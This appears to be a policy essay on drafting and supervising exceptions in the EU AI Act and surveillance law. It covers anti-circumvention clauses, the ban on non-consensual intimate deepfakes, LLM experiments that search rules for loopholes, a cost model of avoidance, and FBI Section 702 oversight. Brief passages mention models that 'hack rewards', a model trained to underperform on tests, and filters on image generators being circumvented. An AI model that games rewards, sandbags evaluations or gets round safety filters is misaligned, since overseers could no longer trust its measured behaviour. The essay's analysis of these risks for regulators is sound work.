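Article 4a of the AI Act, which lets firms process sensitive data to find and correct bias, combines more of these choices than most of the Act's exceptions. Firms may use it only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, may not pass them to anyone else, and must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. They must also record why they needed the data, so an inspector knows which document to ask for. But outside high-risk systems the article creates no duty to look for bias, so a small firm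 that finds the conditions too demanding may choose not to.

The amended definition of a safety component excludes software that only optimises performance, unless a failure would be dangerous. Suppose a vendor sells software that saves energy by adjusting how a lift brakes. Calling it an "optimiser" does not take it outside the definition if a fault could stop the lift from braking. The law firm Paul, Weiss read the Commission's draft guidelines in the same way. Drafting the exception this way works well against relabelling because it depends on what happens when the product fails. However, vendors of harmless products also have to consider failures.

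Drafters often neglect to say whether unlawfully obtained evidence can be used. Many people would accept that a murder trial such as Graham Dwyer's can use phone data stored in breach of EU law. Much less is lost by forbidding an employer to use an unlawfully obtained anger score in a dismissal, and the ban gives the employer less reason to collect the score. Expiry dates can also leave gaps. Surveillance under Section 702 has continued since the statute lapsed, because existing approvals outlive it. A drafter who wants an exception to end on a certain day has to say that permissions granted under it end too.

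### Rules, standards and how often a question arises

Louis Kaplow's economic analysis, *Rules versus Standards* (1992), treats the choice between a closed list and an open standard as a question of when somebody works out what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, the legislature does this before anyone drives, whereas with a standard, such as a ban on "excessive" speed, a court does much of it afterwards.

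A good rule costs more to write than a standard because someone has to study the cases in advance, but a standard costs more each time a driver, lawyer or judge has to apply it. The choice between them therefore depends largely on how often the question arises. Suppose it would cost €300,000 to study which jobs justify a panic detector and list them, and the list would save €2,000 in advice and inspection per employer. The list is cheaper once more than 150 employers face the question. If only three workplaces in Europe would ever want such a detector, a standard is better.

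People who can't afford legal advice have to guess what a standard allows. Some will assume it allows more than it does, and others will give up a use that a court would have allowed. A rule avoids much of this guesswork, but it goes out of date, and a firm can design its product to fall just outside it. The threshold methods in surveillance law show that a fixed number can produce odd results.

The AI Act's exception for "medical or safety reasons" is a standard, and the Commission's guidelines give examples of how it applies. This is a reasonable compromise, since the Commission can revise guidelines faster than the legislature can amend a statute. But a court can disregard the guidelines, so even an employer that follows them closely has less certainty than a rule would give.

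### Clauses against circumvention

The most experience with clauses that deny an advantage to arrangements made to escape a rule comes from tax law. Under the chapter *Measures Against Tax Avoidance* of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, tax authorities must ignore an arrangement if it is "not genuine" and one of its main purposes is a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law. An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality". When authorities ignore an arrangement, the company owes the tax that national law would require without it.

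Suppose a vendor divides its hiring software among three subsidiaries, so that each sells a part that looks merely preparatory. Under a clause like the tax rule, an authority would ask whether the division had any business reason apart from the exemption. If it had none, the authority would treat the three parts as one product. Because the clause applies when gaining the exemption is "one of the main purposes", the vendor could not avoid it by citing a minor second reason.

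The tax clause has an ambiguity that a drafter should not copy. *Article 6 ATAD and 'Non-genuineness' of Arrangements*, an article in EC Tax Review, points out that "non-genuine" might describe arrangements that really exist, ones that exist only on paper, or both. If the term covered only paper arrangements, the vendor could escape by giving each subsidiary an office and some staff.

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) places fixed duties on the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 13 forbids a company to split up its services to stay below the size thresholds, and it also covers attempts to get round the duties themselves (text in Prighter, *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*). *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge* (Franck and Peitz, 2023) explains why the legislature wanted this. A platform barred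 from one profitable practice will look for another with the same result, and amending the law each time is slow.

Franck and Peitz propose a test in three steps. An authority works out what effect the duty was meant to have on the market, then what effect the suspicious practice has, and then whether the practice undoes the intended effect. For example, a booking platform must not forbid hotels to offer lower prices elsewhere, but it might move hotels that do so to the bottom of its search results. If hotels respond by keeping their prices equal, travellers are no better off than they were when the platform's contracts forbade lower prices.

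This test doesn't require proof of what the company intended, so it is easier to use than the tax rule. Franck and Peitz would not apply Article 13 to a general increase in fees or a complete redesign of the business, even if the effects were similar. They also think economic analysis helps less where a duty protects privacy. Much of the AI Act protects rights rather than markets, so a clause modelled on Article 13 would have to compare effects on people, such as what a manager can learn about a worker's feelings.

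The main objection to such clauses is that they make the law less certain, because a firm can obey every word of it and still lose. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance* explains that people may normally choose the cheaper of two lawful ways to arrange their affairs. Some deny that anyone can distinguish this from avoidance. Graham Aaronson, who reviewed the question for the British Treasury, concluded that existing law could not deal with the most egregious schemes. But he warned that a broad clause carried a "real risk of undermining" responsible tax planning, according to Tax Journal. Letting firms ask for approval in advance would reduce that risk, but it would be very expensive and would in practice let the tax authority decide what is allowed.

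Aaronson recommended a clause confined to highly artificial schemes. The law firm Macfarlanes complained in *The GAAR* (2012) that the government's version depended on reasonableness instead, which made ordinary tax planning uncertain. Tax Research UK (2012), a campaigning website, argued that a general clause increases certainty because cheats know they will be caught. That is true for firms far from the line between acceptable and abusive planning, but it doesn't help a firm that is close to the line and acting in good faith. Britain's eventual rule gives such firms some protection, because the tax authority must first consult an independent panel and has to show that nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable.

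The AI Act has no general clause against circumvention. An authority might try to invoke the principle against abusing EU law, which EU courts have developed largely in tax and subsidy cases. A drafter who preferred an explicit clause could copy the milder consequence in the tax directive. A firm caught by the clause would lose the exception and have to comply, but would pay a fine only if it had hidden facts or carried on afterwards. This would make the clause's uncertainty easier to justify, because a firm that misjudged whether it applied would lose less.

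### "Reasonable and adequate" safety measures

A recent example of an open standard is the AI Act's ban on AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

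The Council added these bans to its negotiating position in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission had not proposed them. Member states' comments, published by the Council of the EU (2026), show that Spain made the proposal and that Belgium supported its aim but did not want it to delay the other amendments. Paul, Weiss links the ban to investigations by several regulators into sexualised images made with tools such as X's Grok.

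A person who uses such a system breaks the ban only if they use it in order to make the forbidden material, so accidental results don't count. The provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material, as "nudifier" apps are. The provider of an ordinary image generator also breaks it if the forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to reliably prevent that output and to correct misuse.

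One reason for this wording is that image generators vary. A company that runs one on its own website can check every request and block repeat offenders, while a developer that publishes the weights cannot. A fixed list of measures would suit only one of them, and people trying to get round the filters could read it. A ban on every generator that ever produces a forbidden image would probably remove all of them from the market, including those that illustrators and film studios use. For much the same reason, the legislature defended the wording as a justified limit on free expression and business. In a recital, it lists possible measures, such as cleaning the training data and filtering requests, and expects providers to keep up with the state of the art.

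The case against is that a provider can't tell beforehand whether it has done enough, even though it risks the Act's highest fines. The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the output, whereas the recital accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If people make 20,000 attempts a month to undress someone with a popular generator and its filters stop 99% of them, 200 images still get through. A provider could call this a sufficient reduction, while a victim could say the measures did not reliably prevent the output. The article prevails over the recital if they conflict, so providers should not depend on the recital's weaker wording.

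Critics also have the opposite worry, that "reasonable" could become an excuse. In September, Brennan (2026) reported such a complaint about the Act from CyberSafeKids, an Irish charity, in *Digital safety charity criticises EU over AI Act's 'get-out clauses'*. If most of the industry has weak filters, a provider can claim that its own weak filters are the state of the art.

The standard is still better than a fixed list here because methods of attack change quickly. Regulators could make it more predictable by publishing a minimum test, such as a set of attempts that every generator must refuse, and updating it each year. Providers would have to pass this test to meet the standard, though passing might not be enough.

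The ban may be too strict about testing. The clause on child abuse material allows for lawful testing of a system's safeguards, through defences in national law, but the clause on images of adults has no such exception. Although testers can use pictures of colleagues who consent, they may miss weaknesses that appear only with famous faces.

### A procedure for finding loopholes

Yew and colleagues sort possible avoision of the AI Act into three tiers, according to what the firm tries to escape. Their taxonomy can serve as a procedure for testing a draft before it becomes law:

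1. **Scope.** Ask whether a firm could put its activity outside the law altogether. The paper suggests placing a person between the software and its effect, so that the system only gives advice that the person may ignore. A firm might also run the model abroad and have someone there pass on the conclusions.
2. **Exemptions.** Ask whether a firm could satisfy an exemption without providing the benefit that justifies it. It might publish a model that hardly anyone can afford to run, or call its work research and never publish the results.
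3. **Categories.** Ask whether a firm could move its product, or itself, into a category with lighter duties. It might describe a teaching tool as a general-purpose model, or report only the benchmarks on which a powerful model does badly. A customer might change a system's behaviour through written instructions instead of retraining, to avoid taking on a provider's duties.

The tester keeps an idea only if it meets the paper's definition of avoision. After each fix to the draft, the tester should test it again, starting with the law's scope, because a firm that loses an exemption may try to get outside the law entirely.

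Applying the procedure to the ban on inferring emotions at work quickly turns up possible loopholes. An employer could send video to a consultant outside the EU who reports which workers seem angry. It could also claim that the purpose is safety, or buy the same emotion-inference software labelled as a fatigue monitor.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the cases in their taxonomy are mostly hypotheses and analogies. Some of the analogies are weak. They compare a model trained to underperform in tests with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions, but that cheating was illegal, so it was not avoision by their own definition. They also describe seed producers who used radiation to avoid EU rules on genetic modification, although breeders had irradiated seeds long before those rules existed. The taxonomy is useful for suggesting questions, but it doesn't show how often firms do any of these things.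 Yew and colleagues add that an exploitable gap sometimes leads to socially useful innovation, so a drafter need not close every one.

### Searching with language models

Finding ways round a law takes expert time, and researchers have tried to get language models to do some of the work. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment, described in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 sets of real rules, on subjects such as drug patents and airline tickets, and removed the fixes that institutions had later made to close loopholes. One model proposed plans for doing well under the old rules, a second simulated and scored the results, and training pushed the first towards high-scoring plans. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a fix to the rules and continued.

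Without being told to look for loopholes, the model produced plans that matched 61% of the historical repairs. About 91% of its plans corresponded to a gap that an institution had closed. In the rules on drug patents, it found gaps in the same order that American law had dealt with them, in 2003 and 2013, and then found others that Congress has debated but not closed.

These results are less striking than they first appear. Without the extra training, the same model found 54% of the loopholes when asked for the same number of plans. The historical loopholes are also well documented, so the model may have partly remembered them. On 20 invented sets of rules, whose loopholes it could not have read about, the untrained version did better than the trained one, finding 61% against 52%. Another model did both the simulating and the matching, although people who checked a sample of 100 matches agreed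 with 93.

The most useful finding for drafters is that many of the repairs the software wrote blocked the wording of a plan but not its underlying mechanism. Later plans then used the same mechanism in language that looked more compliant. A drafter who bans "anger scores" after a scandal can expect the same scoring to return as "attitude scores".

Tax law is a harder test, because details decide whether a scheme works. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, collected 36 known American schemes, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct. They gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a scheme. An expert judged that 18 of the 72 answers fully worked. One of these appears to have been new. It used a shared trust fund to give a taxpayer most of a loss and little of the matching gain.

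The models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each scheme so that it could not work, then asked the models whether the scheme was at least arguable. An expert would have rejected all 36, but three reasoning models accepted 12, 14 and 20 of them. A ministry using such a tool would therefore get some real loopholes and many false alarms, and would need experts to separate them.

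Another method is to translate the law into computer code and search it systematically for loopholes. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) does this with selected company and tax rules from several countries. The program generated thousands of corporate structures with the same underlying business and compared their profits after tax. Without loopholes, those profits should have been roughly equal, but they fell into distinct groups. The most profitable group relied heavily on two Dutch provisions behind a notorious scheme called the "Dutch sandwich". The researchers had chosen the rules with that scheme in mind, so the program confirmed a loophole that was already known.

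*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) recommends combining the two methods. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could help translate American tax law into formal rules, but struggled to find an inconsistency without an expert's guidance. A conventional logic program then checked the rules reliably. The combination suits definitions and cross-references, such as the chain that made a voice-recognition company a financial institution in Illinois. It works much less well for a word like "reasonable", because someone must decide what the word means before anyone can code it.

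Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Firms that want to use a loophole have access to the same tools. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 schemes to researchers at the American tax authority but published only five. A legislature has one advantage over these firms because it can search for loopholes before the law takes effect.

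### When avoidance pays

Whether a firm uses a loophole depends partly on money. If complying costs C, the fine is F and the chance of having to pay it is p, using the loophole costs the firm p × F on average. This is cheaper than complying when p is below C/F.

The table sets C at €400,000, the upper estimate that Yew and colleagues cite. It uses the maximum fines for breaking the high-risk rules, which are €15 million or 3% of turnover, with small firms facing the lower of the two.

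| Firm | Maximum fine | Avoidance pays if the chance of a fine is below |
|---|---|---|
| Large, turnover €2 billion | €60 million | 0.7% |
| Large, turnover €500 million or less | €15 million | 2.7% |
| Small, turnover €33 million | €1 million | 40% |
| Small, turnover €5 million | €150,000 | Always |

For the smallest firm, even a fine it was certain to receive would cost less than complying. The last row is an extreme case, since small firms often have simpler products and lower costs, but a rule meant to protect small firms from ruin still weakens their reason to comply. The rule also applies to the new ban, so a small company that earns €200,000 a year from a nudifier app risks a fine of at most €14,000. Withdrawal of the product and criminal prosecution are probably greater threats to it.

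The calculation leaves out several factors. Authorities seldom impose the maximum fine, which makes avoidance more attractive, but the other factors make it less so. A firm that gets caught usually has to comply as well as pay the fine. If it must then spend the full €400,000, the thresholds for fines of €15 million and €1 million fall to 2.6% and 29%. The risk also accumulates, since a 1% chance of a fine each year becomes nearly 5% over five years. The firm may lose customers or face lawsuits, and it has to pay the lawyers and engineers who design the scheme, while many managers obey the law because they think they should.

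The probability p is the chance that an authority examines the firm multiplied by the chance that it then rejects the firm's reading. Suppose the first is 10%. If the exception is so vague that the firm would lose only one case in five, p is 2%, and a firm facing a €15 million fine gains by trying. If a clearer text means the firm would lose nine times in ten, p rises to 9% and it no longer gains. Better drafting can therefore deter avoidance without more inspectors.

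Vagueness discourages honest firms in the same way. Suppose a panic detector would save a steelworks €200,000 by preventing accidents, but a mistaken claim to the exception would cost €15 million. A chance of about 1.3% that an authority wrongly rejects the claim is enough to make the steelworks give up the detector.

### Redrafting "except for safety purposes"

Suppose a law bans inferring workers' emotions "except for safety purposes". Five cases can test the wording:

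- **Packing line:** the logistics company's camera, which reports anger, boredom and low mood to managers all day.
- **Call centre:** software that tracks morale under the name "psychological safety".
- **Crane:** a panic detector that has worked in tests in crane cabs and only pauses the crane.
- **Control tower:** a stress monitor for air-traffic controllers that, in trials, caught dangerous overload that shorter shifts had missed, and that only calls in relief.
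- **Drift:** the same crane detector two years later, when a manager has started using its alerts in appraisals.

Assume that the legislature wanted to allow the crane and the control tower and to forbid the rest. Assume also that each employer reads the clause as widely as its words permit. The drafter then tries six versions:

1. "Except for safety purposes."
2. "Except to protect a person's life or physical health."
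3. "Except to protect the life or physical health of people working with or near lifting machinery."
4. "Except where tests in the same kind of work show that the system detects a specific danger to life or physical health, and no less intrusive measure would prevent that danger equally well."
5. Version 4, adding "and the employer uses the output only to remove that danger".
6. Version 5, but requiring that no other measure could reduce the danger at all.

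| Version | Packing line | Call centre | Crane | Control tower | Drift | Wrong permissions | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | 1 | 0 |
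| 5 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | 0 | 2 |

Defining safety excludes the call centre, but the logistics company can still argue that angry packers have accidents. The closed list in version 3 excludes the logistics company, but also the control tower, which its drafter had not thought of. The necessity test in version 4 decides both cases correctly but misses the drift, because it examines the system and not what the employer later does with the output. Version 6 looks only slightly stricter than version 5, but it forbids every use, since an employer could always reduce the danger a little by hiring another person.

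The counts depend on what the legislature wanted. California's bill would bar employers from ever reading emotions, and someone who favors that rule would count two wrong permissions under version 5.

Version 5 still doesn't settle who decides or what happens after misuse. A fuller clause could add four sentences:

1. The employer must record its tests and the alternatives it considered before it starts, and must prove that the conditions are met.
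2. It must delete the output after each shift, unless there has been an accident.
3. Nobody may use the output against a worker in a decision about pay, discipline or dismissal.
4. The exception, and every use that relies on it, ends after five years unless the legislature renews it.

A small quarry with one crane may not be able to afford the tests these additions require, and would then have to rely on a manufacturer's tests in similar cabs. Whether an authority should also approve each use beforehand depends on how well approval works in practice, and the evidence is mixed.

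The drafter wrote the clause with the five test cases in mind, so its perfect score on them proves little, and it needs to be tested on new ones. Suppose a mine wants to be the first to try a panic detector on its rescue crews. No tests exist "in the same kind of work", so version 5 forbids the trial that would produce them. The drafter could allow a six-month trial with volunteers whose managers never see the output. A firm might then run one "trial" after another, so the clause would also have to limit each workplace to one trial and require the employer to publish the results.

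## Supervising an exception once it is in force

A limit in an exception works only if somebody notices when a user exceeds it. Supervisors can detect this in several ways, but there is good evidence on only some of them.

| Means of control | What it can show | Evidence that it changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Whether the stated reasons are good enough | Good for the FBI's bulk searches, thin elsewhere |
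| Logs with written reasons | Who used the power, when and why | Fairly good, though other reforms came at the same time |
| Public register | Which systems exist | Little so far |
| Published statistics | How often people use a power | Indirect, through later legislation |
| Inspection | Whether the records match what happened | Good, if inspectors can see every use |
| Complaints and lawsuits | What happened to one person | Good where damages are high, poor where victims know nothing |
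| Exclusion of evidence | Whether a use was lawful, if the case reaches court | Some, from interviews with police |

### What a refusal rate means

American judges hardly ever refuse a wiretap request. In 2015, federal and state judges authorised 4,148 wiretaps and refused none, according to the federal courts' annual wiretap report. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused 11 of about 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012.

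Critics call such a court a rubber stamp, while its defenders say that government lawyers send it only strong applications. The refusal rate is consistent with both accounts. Suppose investigators in each of two countries plan 1,000 applications, of which 200 are weak. In the first country, their lawyers fear a strict judge and drop 190 of the weak ones, and the judge refuses the other ten. In the second, the lawyers file all 1,000 and a lax judge refuses 12 of the weak ones. Both judges refuse about 1.2% of the applications they receive, but the lax judge approves 188 weak applications and the strict judge approves none.

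In 2018 the surveillance court received 1,318 applications. It granted 985 as they stood, modified 261, denied 42 in part and denied 30 in full. The judges fully refused only 2.3% of applications, but they altered or refused about a quarter.

The court can also reject an application and later approve an amended version, in which case a count of final outcomes would include only the approval. In February 2025 the court rejected a plan to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because the agencies' rules did not spell out a stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved an amended plan seven weeks later, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

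Even a strict judge depends on the applicant for the facts. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general checked 29 FBI surveillance applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements. The department later judged nearly all the errors minor, but the court had no way to find them.

### From millions of searches to thousands

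The data that American agencies collect under Section 702 include messages to and from Americans. The FBI may search its share of the data for information about an American only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The person searching must have specific facts to support that expectation and must tailor the search to finding that intelligence.

For years many staff ignored or misunderstood this rule. The FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so some staff searched it without knowing. Others ran "batch jobs", searching a long list of names on a single justification. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) lists improper searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 and for over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

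| Year to November | Official count of searches for Americans | Main changes in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None; staff had been choosing a reason from a menu since 2019 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Data left out by default; a lawyer approves batches of 100 or more; staff must type their own reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Yearly training; senior approval for searches on politicians and journalists |
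| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated carelessness; reasons due before the search; a lawyer approves every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | By law, approval and a later audit for every search; almost no searches purely for evidence of crime |
| 2025 | 7,413 | An uncounted search tool switched off, then rebuilt |

Letting FBI staff choose from a menu of ready-made reasons was a weak check. In 2021 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court doubted that a menu selection counted as a written statement of facts, and the FBI then required staff to type their own explanations.

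Changing the default probably had the largest effect. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) gives 3,171,012 searches for the first half of 2021 and 223,041 for the second, a 93% fall. But nearly all of the first figure came from one employee's batch jobs, which looked for possible American victims of Russian hacking, and approval by lawyers started the same summer as the new default. Comparing 2020 with 2022 leaves out the 2021 peak and still gives an 86% fall.

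The evidence for approval is clearest for batch jobs. Staff ran 51 in the spring of 2022 and only two in the nine months from September 2023. Auditors had traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. They have found two that failed the legal standard since lawyers began approving every batch.

The FBI also changed how it counts searches. It originally reported up to 3.4 million for 2021, including repeats, but now counts each search term once, however often staff use it. For 2022 this reduced the figure from around 200,000 to 119,383, so comparing the old 3.4 million with the new 5,518 overstates the fall. The new figure isn't a count of people either, because staff may search for one American by name, phone number and several email addresses. If a batch of 50 terms includes one linked to an American, the FBI counts all 50.

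### What the reviews found

The Justice Department audited 9,089 searches that FBI staff had labelled as concerning Americans in the year from April 2024, and found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard for a search, including 37 that failed only because someone had mistyped a term and 18 because the facts were too weak. Those 68 were about 0.7% of the searches audited, compared with failure rates of about 9.4% in 2021 and 3.1% in 2022. The earlier figures come from samples of field offices, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain.

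An audit that checks only searches labelled as concerning Americans will miss any that staff mislabelled. Auditors therefore also examined 10,667 searches that staff had labelled as not concerning Americans, and found 64 that did.

They had also missed an entire tool. In August 2024 department lawyers learned of a filter that let FBI staff pick out the people in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. The system did not log its use as a search, so nobody had approved, counted or audited those searches. The lawyers thought most uses would have met the standard, since the filter only narrowed an earlier search, but they could not check without records. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, by critics of the programme, argues that the totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) says the similar filters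 in the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling were reportedly in use at the FBI, the NSA and the CIA.

The critics are right about the totals, and the later figures of 5,518 and 7,413 are minimums. But the filter can hardly explain the fall between 2020 and 2022, because staff would have had to move hundreds of thousands of searches to it just as the default changed. That early fall is good evidence that the reforms worked.

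The privacy board's 2026 report favours the programme, but staff issued it when the board had only one of its five members (Nextgov/FCW, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). The report also records that searches on politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI suggested operational need and better training as reasons, but had not formally studied the increase.

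The FBI's deputy director has to approve searches on politicians and journalists, but the FBI could not say how many requests had been refused because it records only those that are approved. A former deputy director said he had turned down several, and another witness remembered "two or three".

Strict supervision may also have prevented some useful searches. FBI employees told the inspector general that colleagues suffered from "audit fatigue" and feared ending up in "FISA jail" over an honest mistake. None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody has studied how many lawful searches staff avoid. Just Security proposes requiring a warrant, since an agent with a weak case would then risk only a refusal. That would remove the fear of punishment, but urgent searches would still need an exception.

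Supervision can weaken again once the numbers look good. The FBI's national security audit unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. The legal duty to audit every search lapsed by 20 April 2026. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, reviewed another FBI power, the preliminary inquiries called assessments, and found that the FBI relied on staff to report their own breaches. The FBI accepted that this probably undercounts breaches.

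### Registers, statistics, lawsuits and excluded evidence

The FBI changed the default before it first published its search figures in 2022, so publication did not cause the largest fall in searches. Auditors and judges with access to the records had pushed for that change. The published figures mattered later, when Congress debated the 2024 law and critics could cite data as well as anecdotes.

A public register works only if someone compares it with the AI systems in use. For example, a journalist who sees a recruitment tool advertised can check whether the register lists it.

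Lawsuits can change conduct quickly when the law sets high damages. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under the Illinois biometric law by agreeing to stop offering its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. Unlike those plaintiffs, people affected by a hidden system seldom know whom to sue.

A rule excluding unlawfully obtained evidence affects only uses that end in a trial. When a researcher interviewed Chicago narcotics officers in the 1980s, most said that losing evidence in court had taught them to search more carefully, but they also described officers who lied to save a case. The rule has less effect where courts admit the evidence despite the breach, as in Graham Dwyer's case.

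### The AI Act's tools

Article 80 of the AI Act deals with providers that wrongly declare a system not high-risk. If a national authority has sufficient reason to doubt the declaration, it evaluates the system. If it finds that the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to comply by a set date. It also alerts the Commission and other states if people use the system abroad. A provider faces a fine if it fails to comply or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

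That last provision is the closest the Act comes to an anti-circumvention clause. It is lenient on honest mistakes, but the authority has to prove the motive. Suppose a vendor describes its CV tool as "preparatory" in its written assessment, having emailed its engineers to remove the word "ranking" from the screen before the assessment. The email would be strong evidence, but the authority would need to ask for it. Article 80 will matter little until the high-risk duties begin.

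Police must notify national authorities each time they use live face recognition. Those authorities send yearly reports to the Commission, which include how many requests for authorisation the courts or independent bodies decided and the results. The Commission then publishes combined figures without sensitive operational details. If the reports give only approvals and refusals, the figures will be as hard to interpret as those on American wiretaps. The Commission writes the template, so it could also ask how many requests judges narrowed and how many the police withdrew.

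The closed part of the EU database covers police and migration systems, and only the Commission and the national supervisor, often the data-protection authority, can read it. Outsiders therefore can't notice a missing entry, and the people subject to these systems are the least able to find out about them in other ways. Publishing the number of entries for each agency would reveal little about methods and would at least show which agencies have registered no systems.

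Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. If a government itself breaks the Act, for example by letting its police use live biometric recognition beyond the three permitted aims, the Commission can bring an infringement case before the CJEU. This is slow; the case over Hungary's law on LGBT content took almost five years from the first formal letter to the judgment.

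### The record to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there are no known fines under the AI Act and no known infringement cases over it. Denmark's first inspections and Italy's warning to Myndoor remain the clearest examples of national activity.

Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. By a widely reported count, only eight of the 27 had designated the required single contact point by March 2026. Designation is a weak measure of readiness to supervise, because an authority also needs staff, money and powers under national law before it can inspect anything. No reliable later count of authorities that have all three is known.

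The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and its unit for evaluating models reportedly has 36. That may be enough to examine a few of the most powerful models closely, but it is a small staff for an office that now also supervises many systems built on those models.

### Auditing 100 claimed uses

An auditor can learn a good deal from 100 uses of an exception, as long as the auditor, not the organisation, picks them from the system's logs.

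1. **Request** the log entry for each use, the written reason, the approval, the output, a list of everyone who received it, and a record of what they did next. Ask also for all refused and withdrawn requests from the same period.
2. **Draw a second sample** from uses that nobody labelled as relying on the exception, and ask engineers which functions the log doesn't record.
3. **Count** the uses with no reason, a reason written afterwards, or a missing or expired approval. Count separately those that went beyond the approval, did not fit the exception, or fed a later decision outside its purpose.
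4. **Separate** typing errors from failures of substance, since a single total hides the difference.

If a random sample of 100 uses of an exception is checked and all 100 pass, up to about 3% of all uses could still be improper, which would be 300 in an organisation with 10,000 uses. If five of the 100 fail, the true share of improper uses is probably between 2% and 11%. Some patterns of use deserve a closer look even if each use seems acceptable on its own.

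| Pattern | Possible stretching | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 reasons share the same wording | Staff paste in a formula | One operation required many uses |
| Approvals take under a minute | Nobody reads the requests | The cases are simple repeats |
| Most "urgent" uses fall in office hours | Staff are avoiding prior approval | Incidents happen when the site is busy |
| One person makes most of the claims | Misunderstanding or abuse | That person is the specialist |
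| Claims drop but the workload does not | Staff have moved to an unlogged tool | Staff have become more careful |

The crane detector shows why the auditor must follow the output. Its log might record 100 alerts, each of which properly paused the crane. If 30 of those alerts also appear in personnel files, the employer has used them for something the exception does not cover, and an auditor who checked only the log would miss it.

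### Does publicity harm investigations?

Police and intelligence agencies object that published details help the people they are looking for. If a police force reveals which stations it watches, a suspect can avoid them. In a small country, even a statistic such as "one use, for an abduction" may identify the case.

Security is a good reason to withhold locations, names and current operations, but a poor reason to withhold totals. The American government publishes the number of Section 702 surveillance targets every year, even though it describes the programme as vital. Inspectors with security clearance can see the full records, and the public can receive the totals some months later.

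Those figures need some detail to be useful. Readers could not tell from a total of 200 live searches whether the exception was being stretched, because 150 of them might have concerned demonstrations. A government could break the total down by purpose and type of offence, add the number of requests that judges refused or narrowed, and print "fewer than five" where an exact number might expose a case.
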